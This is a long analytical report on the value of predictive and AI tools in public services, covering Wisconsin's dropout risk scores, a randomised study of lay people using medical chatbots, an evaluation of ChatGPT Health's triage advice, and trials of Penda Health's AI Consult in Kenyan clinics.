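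Students' surroundings predict dropout so well in Wisconsin because its districts are sharply divided by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Their graduation rates were close to 70%, about the same as for students labeled high-risk. More than two thirds of their students were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The state can identify these schools without machine learning, and it can give a school things it cannot give one student, such as smaller classes or better buildings.

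However, this approach overlooks struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the students in the test fell outside the school model's high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-funded schools, where counsellors are more likely to have time for them. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

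Using school data might also reduce a legal risk. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson) cites Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who explains that when an American government body takes race into account, it must do so in a narrow way that serves a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts sounds compelling, but the justification for using race weakens if the system does not prevent any, so the uncertainty about its effect makes its legal basis uncertain too.

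### What a prediction is worth

A dropout score can affect graduation only through a school's decisions. Even an accurate score makes no difference if a counsellor would have chosen the same students for tutoring without it, or has no tutoring to offer. Its value therefore depends on how many students the school can help, how well that help works and how the school would otherwise have chosen them.

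In a hypothetical district of 1,000 students, 100 will not graduate on time without help. Tutoring enables one in five of those it reaches to graduate on time and makes no difference to the other students. The district uses the current score to fill 100 tutoring places, and 30 go to students who need the help and 70 to students who do not. If the district adds another 100 places, they go to students further down the list, of whom only 20 need the help.

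| Arrangement | Places | Students reached who need the help | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no score | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Current score | 100 | 30 | 6 |
| Better score | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| Current score, more places | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Current score, tutoring that rescues two in five | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| Better score, tutoring that does not work | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Doubling the places adds four graduates, while the better score adds two, but the better choice also depends on cost. If a place costs $1,000, the 100 extra places cost $100,000, or $25,000 per additional graduate. The better score costs less per additional graduate if the district can get it for less than $50,000.

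Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns this comparison into a general formula. Let α be the share of people an institution can help, and let γ be the square root of the share of variation in benefit that its predictions explain. He divides the gain from slightly wider access by the gain from slightly better prediction. In his simplest model, this prediction-access ratio is:

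γ / α

Suppose the predictions explain 9% of the variation, so that γ is 0.3, and the institution can help 5% of people. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, so a small increase in access does about six times as much good as an equal increase in γ. Expanding access is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than six times as much. For yes-or-no results, the ratio is usually even larger.

The formula assumes that the help benefits most people, that the institution knows its costs and that it can predict who will benefit. DEWS did not meet the last condition because it estimated who was at risk, not who would benefit from help. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who is likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city. The prediction may be right, but tutoring will not keep the student there.

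Some agencies care more about reaching the people in most need than about the total benefit. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) measured success at this by the share of the worst-off whom an agency finds. In their mathematical model, better prediction brings the largest gains when the existing system predicts almost nothing, or when it is already nearly perfect and the agency has exactly enough places for the people it is looking for. Between those extremes, where most current systems operate, an agency can usually find more of the worst-off by adding capacity than by improving prediction. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers to identify those at risk of long-term unemployment.

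### Should anyone use such scores?

Wang and colleagues object to all "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and found that their seven objections applied to all eight. One objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. Others are that developers often predict a poor substitute for what they care about, that social outcomes are hard to predict at all, and that people have little chance to contest the result. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate, and that developers and the institutions using them should have to justify them before critics have to prove harm.

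The Wisconsin case supports some parts of this argument better than others. As Wang and colleagues would expect, the weak point was turning predictions into useful decisions. The two students in The Markup's article learned of the scores only when a reporter contacted them, and students cannot dispute a score they don't know about. But graduating on time is close to what the state wanted, and the scores predicted it reasonably well. The consequences were also milder than in Wang and colleagues' example of pretrial detention, since the label was meant to bring extra help. The label could still do harm if teachers expected less of a labelled student, and one of the two students called it "unmotivating".

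The first two rows of the table provide the best argument for scores. With only 100 places, replacing a lottery with the current score raises the number of extra graduates from 2 to 6, as large a gain as doubling the places brings later in the table. When there is not enough effective help for everyone, somebody has to choose who receives it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules are often crude and that human judgement can be inconsistent and biased. But schools do not normally hold lotteries, so it is fairer to compare individual scores with a teacher's knowledge of the class or with school-level data. Their advantage over those may be small.

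The order of the list also matters more when places are scarce. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that when an agency serves the highest-ranked category first, relative differences between social groups can grow as the number of places falls. Suppose two groups have 200 students each, and the high-risk category contains 80 from the first group and 20 from the second. With 250 places, the district helps everyone in that category and half of the remaining students, or 70% of the first group and 55% of the second. With 100 places, it helps 40% and 10%. This wider gap may be right if the first group has greater needs. But if the scores misjudge one group, as they did in Wisconsin, the same mistake harms its members more when help is scarce.

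### After October 2023

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS scores from its website on 12 October 2023, along with those of a related system that predicted readiness for college and work. In a letter to districts, officials called this a pause while they explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students, and they told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. They did not mention race or the research on graduation in the letter, although a spokesman had told García Mathewson a few weeks earlier that the department had heard concerns for some time.

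In August 2026, almost three years later, the department's page about the scores still described their future as under evaluation. Schools continue to receive other information, including dashboards on absenteeism (Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, 2023), which the agency also classes as early warning tools.

Graduation has risen in the meantime. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* gives an on-time rate of 92% for 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10. Most of those students entered high school in 2021, when counsellors could still look up the scores, so the rise does not show that the scores were useless. The first students to start high school after the withdrawal are due to graduate in 2028, and even then a change in the statewide rate could have many causes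 besides the withdrawal.

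## Medical chatbots: correct answers that did not reach the user

Wisconsin kept no record of what schools did with a dropout score. Researchers can study how people use a medical chatbot's answers more closely, because each conversation leaves a transcript. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in a randomised experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They tested three large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models nearly always named a relevant illness when they received a full description of the case, but most people who used them did not name one.

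### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life and must decide what to do. The illnesses included a cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right choice among five: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

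Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and listed the medical conditions they based that choice on. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group and counted a list as correct if it contained at least one condition from the doctors' list.

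They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, without a human user, and asked it the same two questions.

### Where the answers were lost

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

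On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using them did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, so testing the models alone would not have predicted which did best with users. The margins of error in conversation overlap, however, so that ranking is uncertain.

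Information was first lost when users described their symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people given the haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

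The chatbots also caused some of the failures. When users reported a stiff neck and a severe headache, the chatbots should have asked how the pain began instead of relying on users to mention it. Some models also focused on an unimportant detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, or added wrong suggestions to a correct answer. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

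Correct answers were also lost between the chatbot's reply and the user's final answer. The chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Some users did not adopt a correct suggestion at all. One participant withheld information to test the chatbot, and another trusted it because it "seemed pretty confident".

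The rows of the table are not strict conditional probabilities, so they cannot be multiplied like the steps in the rent supplement example. The first row comes from separate tests with no users, so it does not describe the conversations in the second row. Users could also name a correct condition that the chatbot had never mentioned. Suppose that in 100 conversations the chatbot mentions a relevant condition in 66, and 34 users give a correct final answer. Dividing 34 by 66 gives 52%, but this is the share of users who adopted a good suggestion only if all 34 had received one. If 10 of them had thought of the answer themselves after a conversation that never mentioned it, the share is 24 out of 66, or 36%.

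### Choosing where to seek care

The choice of care may matter more to a patient than the name of the illness, since someone who suspects the wrong condition but still calls an ambulance will get help. The models were much weaker at choosing care than at naming the illness. Alone, they chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. Participants using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and did not differ statistically significantly from the control group. Random guessing among the five options would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

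Better communication would therefore have helped less here than with naming medical conditions. Even if every user had given the model the whole scenario and followed its advice exactly, more than two in five of their choices would still have been wrong.

The participants were acting, which limits what the experiment can show about real illness. A frightened person may describe symptoms badly but may also try harder to get a useful answer. They can also check details that a written scenario leaves out. The scenarios were also mostly about common conditions, for which a search engine may be unusually helpful.

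### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

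*MTDiag* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing diagnostic conversations, points out that an exam question already contains everything needed to answer it. Patients cannot reliably identify and report every symptom that matters, so a chatbot has to ask for the missing facts. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o and two other models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether breathlessness gets worse when the patient lies flat, a sign of heart failure. In another 40%, the model had enough information but gave a vague answer or recommended general tests instead of a diagnosis.

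Simulated patients did not reproduce the results of human users, though they seem to be a cheap way to test a whole conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, well above the human results. They also behaved too uniformly, with either all ten or none choosing the right care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

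Even an overoptimistic simulation would be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting human success in each scenario from simulated success. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For choice of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict where people would fail. A likely reason is that a language model given the scenario does not forget or overlook symptoms as people do.

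### What studies of newer models add

The three models date from 2024, and developers have released several better generations since. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of their study using 2026 models, so their figures do not establish the failure rates of current chatbots.

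Newer models have more medical knowledge. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. All of them gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. They did poorly at the earlier step of listing possible explanations for a patient's first symptoms, and The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* puts the failure rate for that step at 80%. People at home usually consult a chatbot at this early stage, before any examination or blood test.

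Some developers are trying to improve the conversation itself. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four small studies, with 163 participants in total, of how people discuss their own health questions with chatbots. They then built a chatbot that asks for missing details. In a blinded, randomised comparison, participants rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. Its questions address the first loss in the table, but the ratings do not show whether anyone reached a better decision.

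Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians followed each conversation live. None of the conversations met the researchers' preset criteria for stopping it, but the physicians stepped in to correct or complete up to six. Because every patient used the chatbot, the study cannot show whether they did better than they would have with a nurse or a paper form.

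The most favourable result concerns a dedicated symptom-assessment platform. Xi (2026), on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues, who looked at both the care patients had intended to seek and the care they actually sought after using the platform. They found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of health services. Evidence about actual care is rare in this field. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments and surveys on symptom chatbots relied largely on what people said they intended to do. The result may not carry over to general chatbots, because a tool built for one purpose may guide its users better.

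A Chinese trial could provide a closer comparison with the British experiment. Veeva's registry entry, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes a randomised comparison between a chatbot and ordinary internet search for diagnosing common illnesses and deciding on care. The researchers enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but they do not appear to have published the results.

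### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched a health version of its chatbot on 7 January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). The following month *Nature Medicine* published a test of it by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Unlike the British experiment, this test involved no members of the public. Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers compared the tool's advice on how urgently to seek care with the clinicians' judgement.

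Healthcare Brew, a trade publication, reports that ChatGPT Health failed to send patients to an emergency department in 52% of the cases that needed one. It handled stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly. The failures involved worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It also told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home that they should take further steps, such as booking an appointment. These errors were in the chatbot's advice itself, not in how users understood or acted on it.

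An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gives a misleading picture of real use. But the Mount Sinai researchers had argued in their paper that if the tool misses emergencies when it has clear clinical information, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that patients write.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found some support for OpenAI's complaint. The 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about variants of the only four descriptions for which the emergency department was the sole acceptable answer. The instructions also made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the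 four descriptions to six other models, in their original form and in two rewritten forms.

| Form of the test | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, forced to choose a letter | 17% |
| Patient's wording, forced to choose a letter | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free reply | 50% |

Allowing a free reply made the measured result worse, contrary to what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But every free reply counted as an error told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring classed as "within 24–48 hours". Many replies also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, which a single-message test cannot follow up on. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies the tool would miss in use. The failures on asthma and ketoacidosis still matter, because a patient who waits a day with either condition can die.

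In July 2026, OpenAI began offering the service to adults across the United States and let them connect their medical records, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The records could supply facts that users forget, such as their medicines or earlier diagnoses, but they will not show how a new symptom began, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers the British and American studies together and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. The British results support the advice about diagnosis better than the advice about urgency. People with a chatbot were worse than people with a search engine at naming their illness, but about equally poor at choosing care.

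### Doctors with the same tools

Access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores in an earlier trial, even though medical training should make it easier to describe a case and judge a suggested diagnosis. In the trial, which Medical Brief describes, 50 American doctors worked through six case histories. Those with access to GPT-4 scored about 76% and those without about 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Many doctors kept their own diagnosis when the chatbot suggested a better one, and few knew how to make full use of it.

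A later randomised trial changed how clinicians worked with a chatbot. The clinician and the chatbot assessed the case independently, and the chatbot then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the chatbot gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The chatbot alone reached 90%, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of either joint workflow.

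The new workflows closed about half to two thirds of the 15-point gap between the chatbot and the clinicians with conventional resources. They may have helped by making disagreements explicit, so that a doctor could no longer overlook a rival diagnosis. But the trial had no group with ordinary chatbot access, and its cases differed from those in the earlier trial, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the workflows.

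Giving users access to a chatbot is sometimes enough to improve their answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one did so 32.4% of the time. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports no improvement in speed or accuracy when teams of students used a model during simulated emergencies. Those teams talked less among themselves and often deferred to the model, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team that used it chose a wrong answer. Encouraging users to accept more of a chatbot's advice would have helped the doctors in the GPT-4 trial, but these teams would have done worse.

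These four trials used written or simulated cases, but a trial in Kenyan clinics followed real patients to test whether better decisions also improved their health.

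## AI advice in Kenyan clinics: better decisions, no measured change in outcomes

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Since 2024 these officers have had access to AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to check their notes. AI Consult works from a clinician's record of an examination, whereas the chatbots in the British experiment depended on what untrained users told them.

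### From notes to alerts

Officers type their notes into an electronic medical record. Whenever an officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, AI Consult sends the record so far to the model, without the patient's name. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible replies. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert marks a danger to the patient and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the decision or keep it.

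OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the anaemia was missing, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

### Getting officers to act on the alerts

The first version of AI Consult worked only when an officer clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that officers tended to skip it when a case looked familiar.

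Officers often asked for the model's advice and then did not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which officers had asked for advice. In 62% of them, the officers changed nothing in response. In 362 cases, they kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the model's guidance was helpful. The model also made harmful suggestions in 115 consultations, and officers adopted 67 of these fully or partly.

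In January 2025 Penda made the checks automatic. Its designers had first intended to run them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. So the designers moved the checks to the end of each part of the record. They added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, and they made the program more lenient about gaps in the medical history so that officers would not tire of alerts.

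Penda switched on this version for a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the program logged alerts without showing them. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. During this month, an infant with fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which red alerts had recommended oxygen. Reviewers could not tell whether the officer had seen them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably.

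Penda's staff watched officers use the tool and found that it had become slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so managers coached them to write during the visit. From March, experienced colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and Penda told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

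The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. The model stayed the same, but Penda had improved the software and coached the officers, who had also gained practice, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Fewer errors in the notes

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis. OpenAI also selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5 without knowing which officers had the tool. Korom and colleagues counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error.

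After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the error rates uncertain, but it does not obviously favour either group, because the raters did not know who had used the tool.

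A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. If an officer who had always asked about vomiting started writing down the answer, the visit would look better to a rater even though the patient received the same care.

A study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), suggests this concern is justified. Health workers there wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, although the health workers had changed their prescriptions for more than half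 of the patients.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% did not respond. Among those who responded, 3.8% in the AI Consult group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool's effect on patients directly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, each counted in the group of the officer they saw. They randomised officers rather than patients, a design called a cluster-randomised trial, because an officer who learned something from the tool with one patient might apply it to the next.

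The endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently reviewed every reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

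Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means a result was less common with AI Consult.

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
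|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Higher rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Higher rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Higher rating for complete notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

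The adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic 585 of 675 patients saw an officer without the tool, and at another 1,088 of 1,489 saw an officer with it.

Suppose AI Consult cuts treatment failures from 4% to 3% of patients at a clinic with difficult cases, and from 1.2% to 0.9% at a clinic with easier ones. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients treated with the tool attend the first clinic, 99 of the 4,000 (2.5%) have a treatment failure. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 patients treated without the tool attend that clinic, 76 (1.9%) do. The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful in the combined figures.

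The panel rated 2,000 sets of notes and again favoured AI Consult, but officers with the tool were no better at using antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients. There were 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths, and an independent panel attributed none of them to AI Consult. The panel also examined 1,000 replies that had triggered red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. With so few serious events, the trial could have missed a rare harm, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that care is equally safe with and without the tool.

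Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these 1,000 cases, followed part of it in 57%, and followed none of it in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial offered officers no extra incentive to follow the alerts, so it measured the tool's effect when officers often did not fully use its good advice.

### Why fewer errors may not change outcomes

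Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, because many common conditions clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). In the trial, about 98% of the patients whose officers worked without AI Consult had no treatment failure.

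Many errors are also harmless, at least in the short term. Raters in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but in the later trial at the same clinics, treatment failed within two weeks for only about 2% of patients, so most of those errors cannot have led to a failure in that time. In the 2024 consultations that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, physicians found a safety concern in 547 of the officers' initial notes, but in 54% of those cases they thought harm was unlikely or would not occur.

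Patients did not always get treatment after a diagnosis. Officers in the trial newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 adults, but only 59, about one in five, started treatment. Some of the others may have needed a second reading first. Of the patients whom officers identified as at risk of diabetes, only about 5% had a test. Penda's clinics have laboratories, regular medical supplies and links to specialists. At a clinic without these, advice to order a test or prescribe a drug might have no effect.

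Some benefits would also appear too late for the trial to detect. A patient with untreated anaemia or high blood pressure may not return to a clinic within 14 days, even if the condition causes serious illness later.

### What the trial could have detected

A statistically non-significant result does not show that the tool has no effect. The interval for treatment failure runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm all remain possible.

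The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that failures fell by 16%, the same proportion as diagnostic errors in the 2025 study. The rate would go from 2.0% to 1.68%. The number of patients each group needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

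Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With rates of 0.02 and 0.0168, n is about 27,700.

A cluster-randomised trial needs more patients than this because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The researchers had assumed that clustering would increase the required number by half.

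| Failure rate with the tool, if 2.0% without it | Patients per group before clustering | Both groups, allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (the effect the trial planned for) | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 1.54% (23% lower, close to the trial's estimate) | 12,900 | 38,700 |
| 1.68% (16% lower) | 27,700 | 83,000 |
| 1.92% (4% lower) | 471,000 | 1.4 million |

The last row, which may be the most realistic, assumes that diagnostic errors cause only a quarter of treatment failures and that the tool prevents 16% of that quarter. With 9,347 patients analysed, the trial had only about a 15% chance of detecting even the fall to 1.68%.

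In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, estimates that detecting a benefit would require about 139,000 patients. The number depends on the outcome measured and on how small a benefit the researchers want to detect. They considered extending the trial to measure serious events, but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

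The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Officers with and without AI Consult worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. Some officers without it may have learned from the 2024 version, which Penda had offered at all its clinics.

### Better care or better outcomes

PATH (2025), the global health non-profit that sponsored the trial, announced that the trial's aims included fewer missed diagnoses and fewer unnecessary repeat visits. Missed diagnoses are an intermediate measure of the patient's health, while repeat visits come closer to showing whether the patient recovered. People can therefore reach different conclusions about the tool depending on which kind of measure they give more weight.

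One view is that better care is worth having in itself. A patient has good reason to want a correct diagnosis even if the illness would have passed untreated, and an error that is usually harmless may occasionally be disastrous. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Finding the defect could matter a great deal to that child without visibly changing a two-week failure rate among thousands of patients.

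The model cost about 4 US cents per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with AI Consult. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff.

Outcomes based on patients' behaviour can mislead too. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged itself only by this measure could improve its figures by prescribing whatever patients wanted.

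The opposing view is that patient outcomes should decide whether health services adopt such tools. A health ministry choosing between this software and more nurses or medicines needs to know what each would do for patients. *Is AI actually improving care outcomes?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a warning from Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg that research funding may favour novelty and performance scores over rigorous tests of clinical benefit. The Nigerian results show how a plan can impress a reader without improving care in the clinic. Using the tool can also lengthen visits. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16 minutes for officers with AI Consult and 13 for those without it, although in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

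The two views are easiest to reconcile when other research has already linked a clinical action to better health. Clinicians don't need a new outcomes trial to justify giving oxygen to an infant who lacks it, but writing a longer note may not help the patient. Penda can reasonably keep a cheap tool that improves its officers' recorded decisions and has shown no sign of harm, as long as it keeps watching for rare harms. The case for a national health service to buy the tool is weaker. The trial found no improvement in antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, so the main evidence of better care is the panel's ratings of notes.

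## Breast screening software: an early disappointment and a later success

It is easier to see whether fewer errors help patients in breast screening than it was in the 14-day Kenyan trial, because a cancer that radiologists miss may cause symptoms before the next screening. Older image-reading software did well in laboratory tests but did not improve screening in the United States. With newer software, Swedish radiologists found more cancers while doing far less reading.

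### From invitation to diagnosis

A breast screening programme regularly invites women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74. Radiologists read the images, and if they see something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. These may include a biopsy, in which doctors take a tissue sample to check for cancer.

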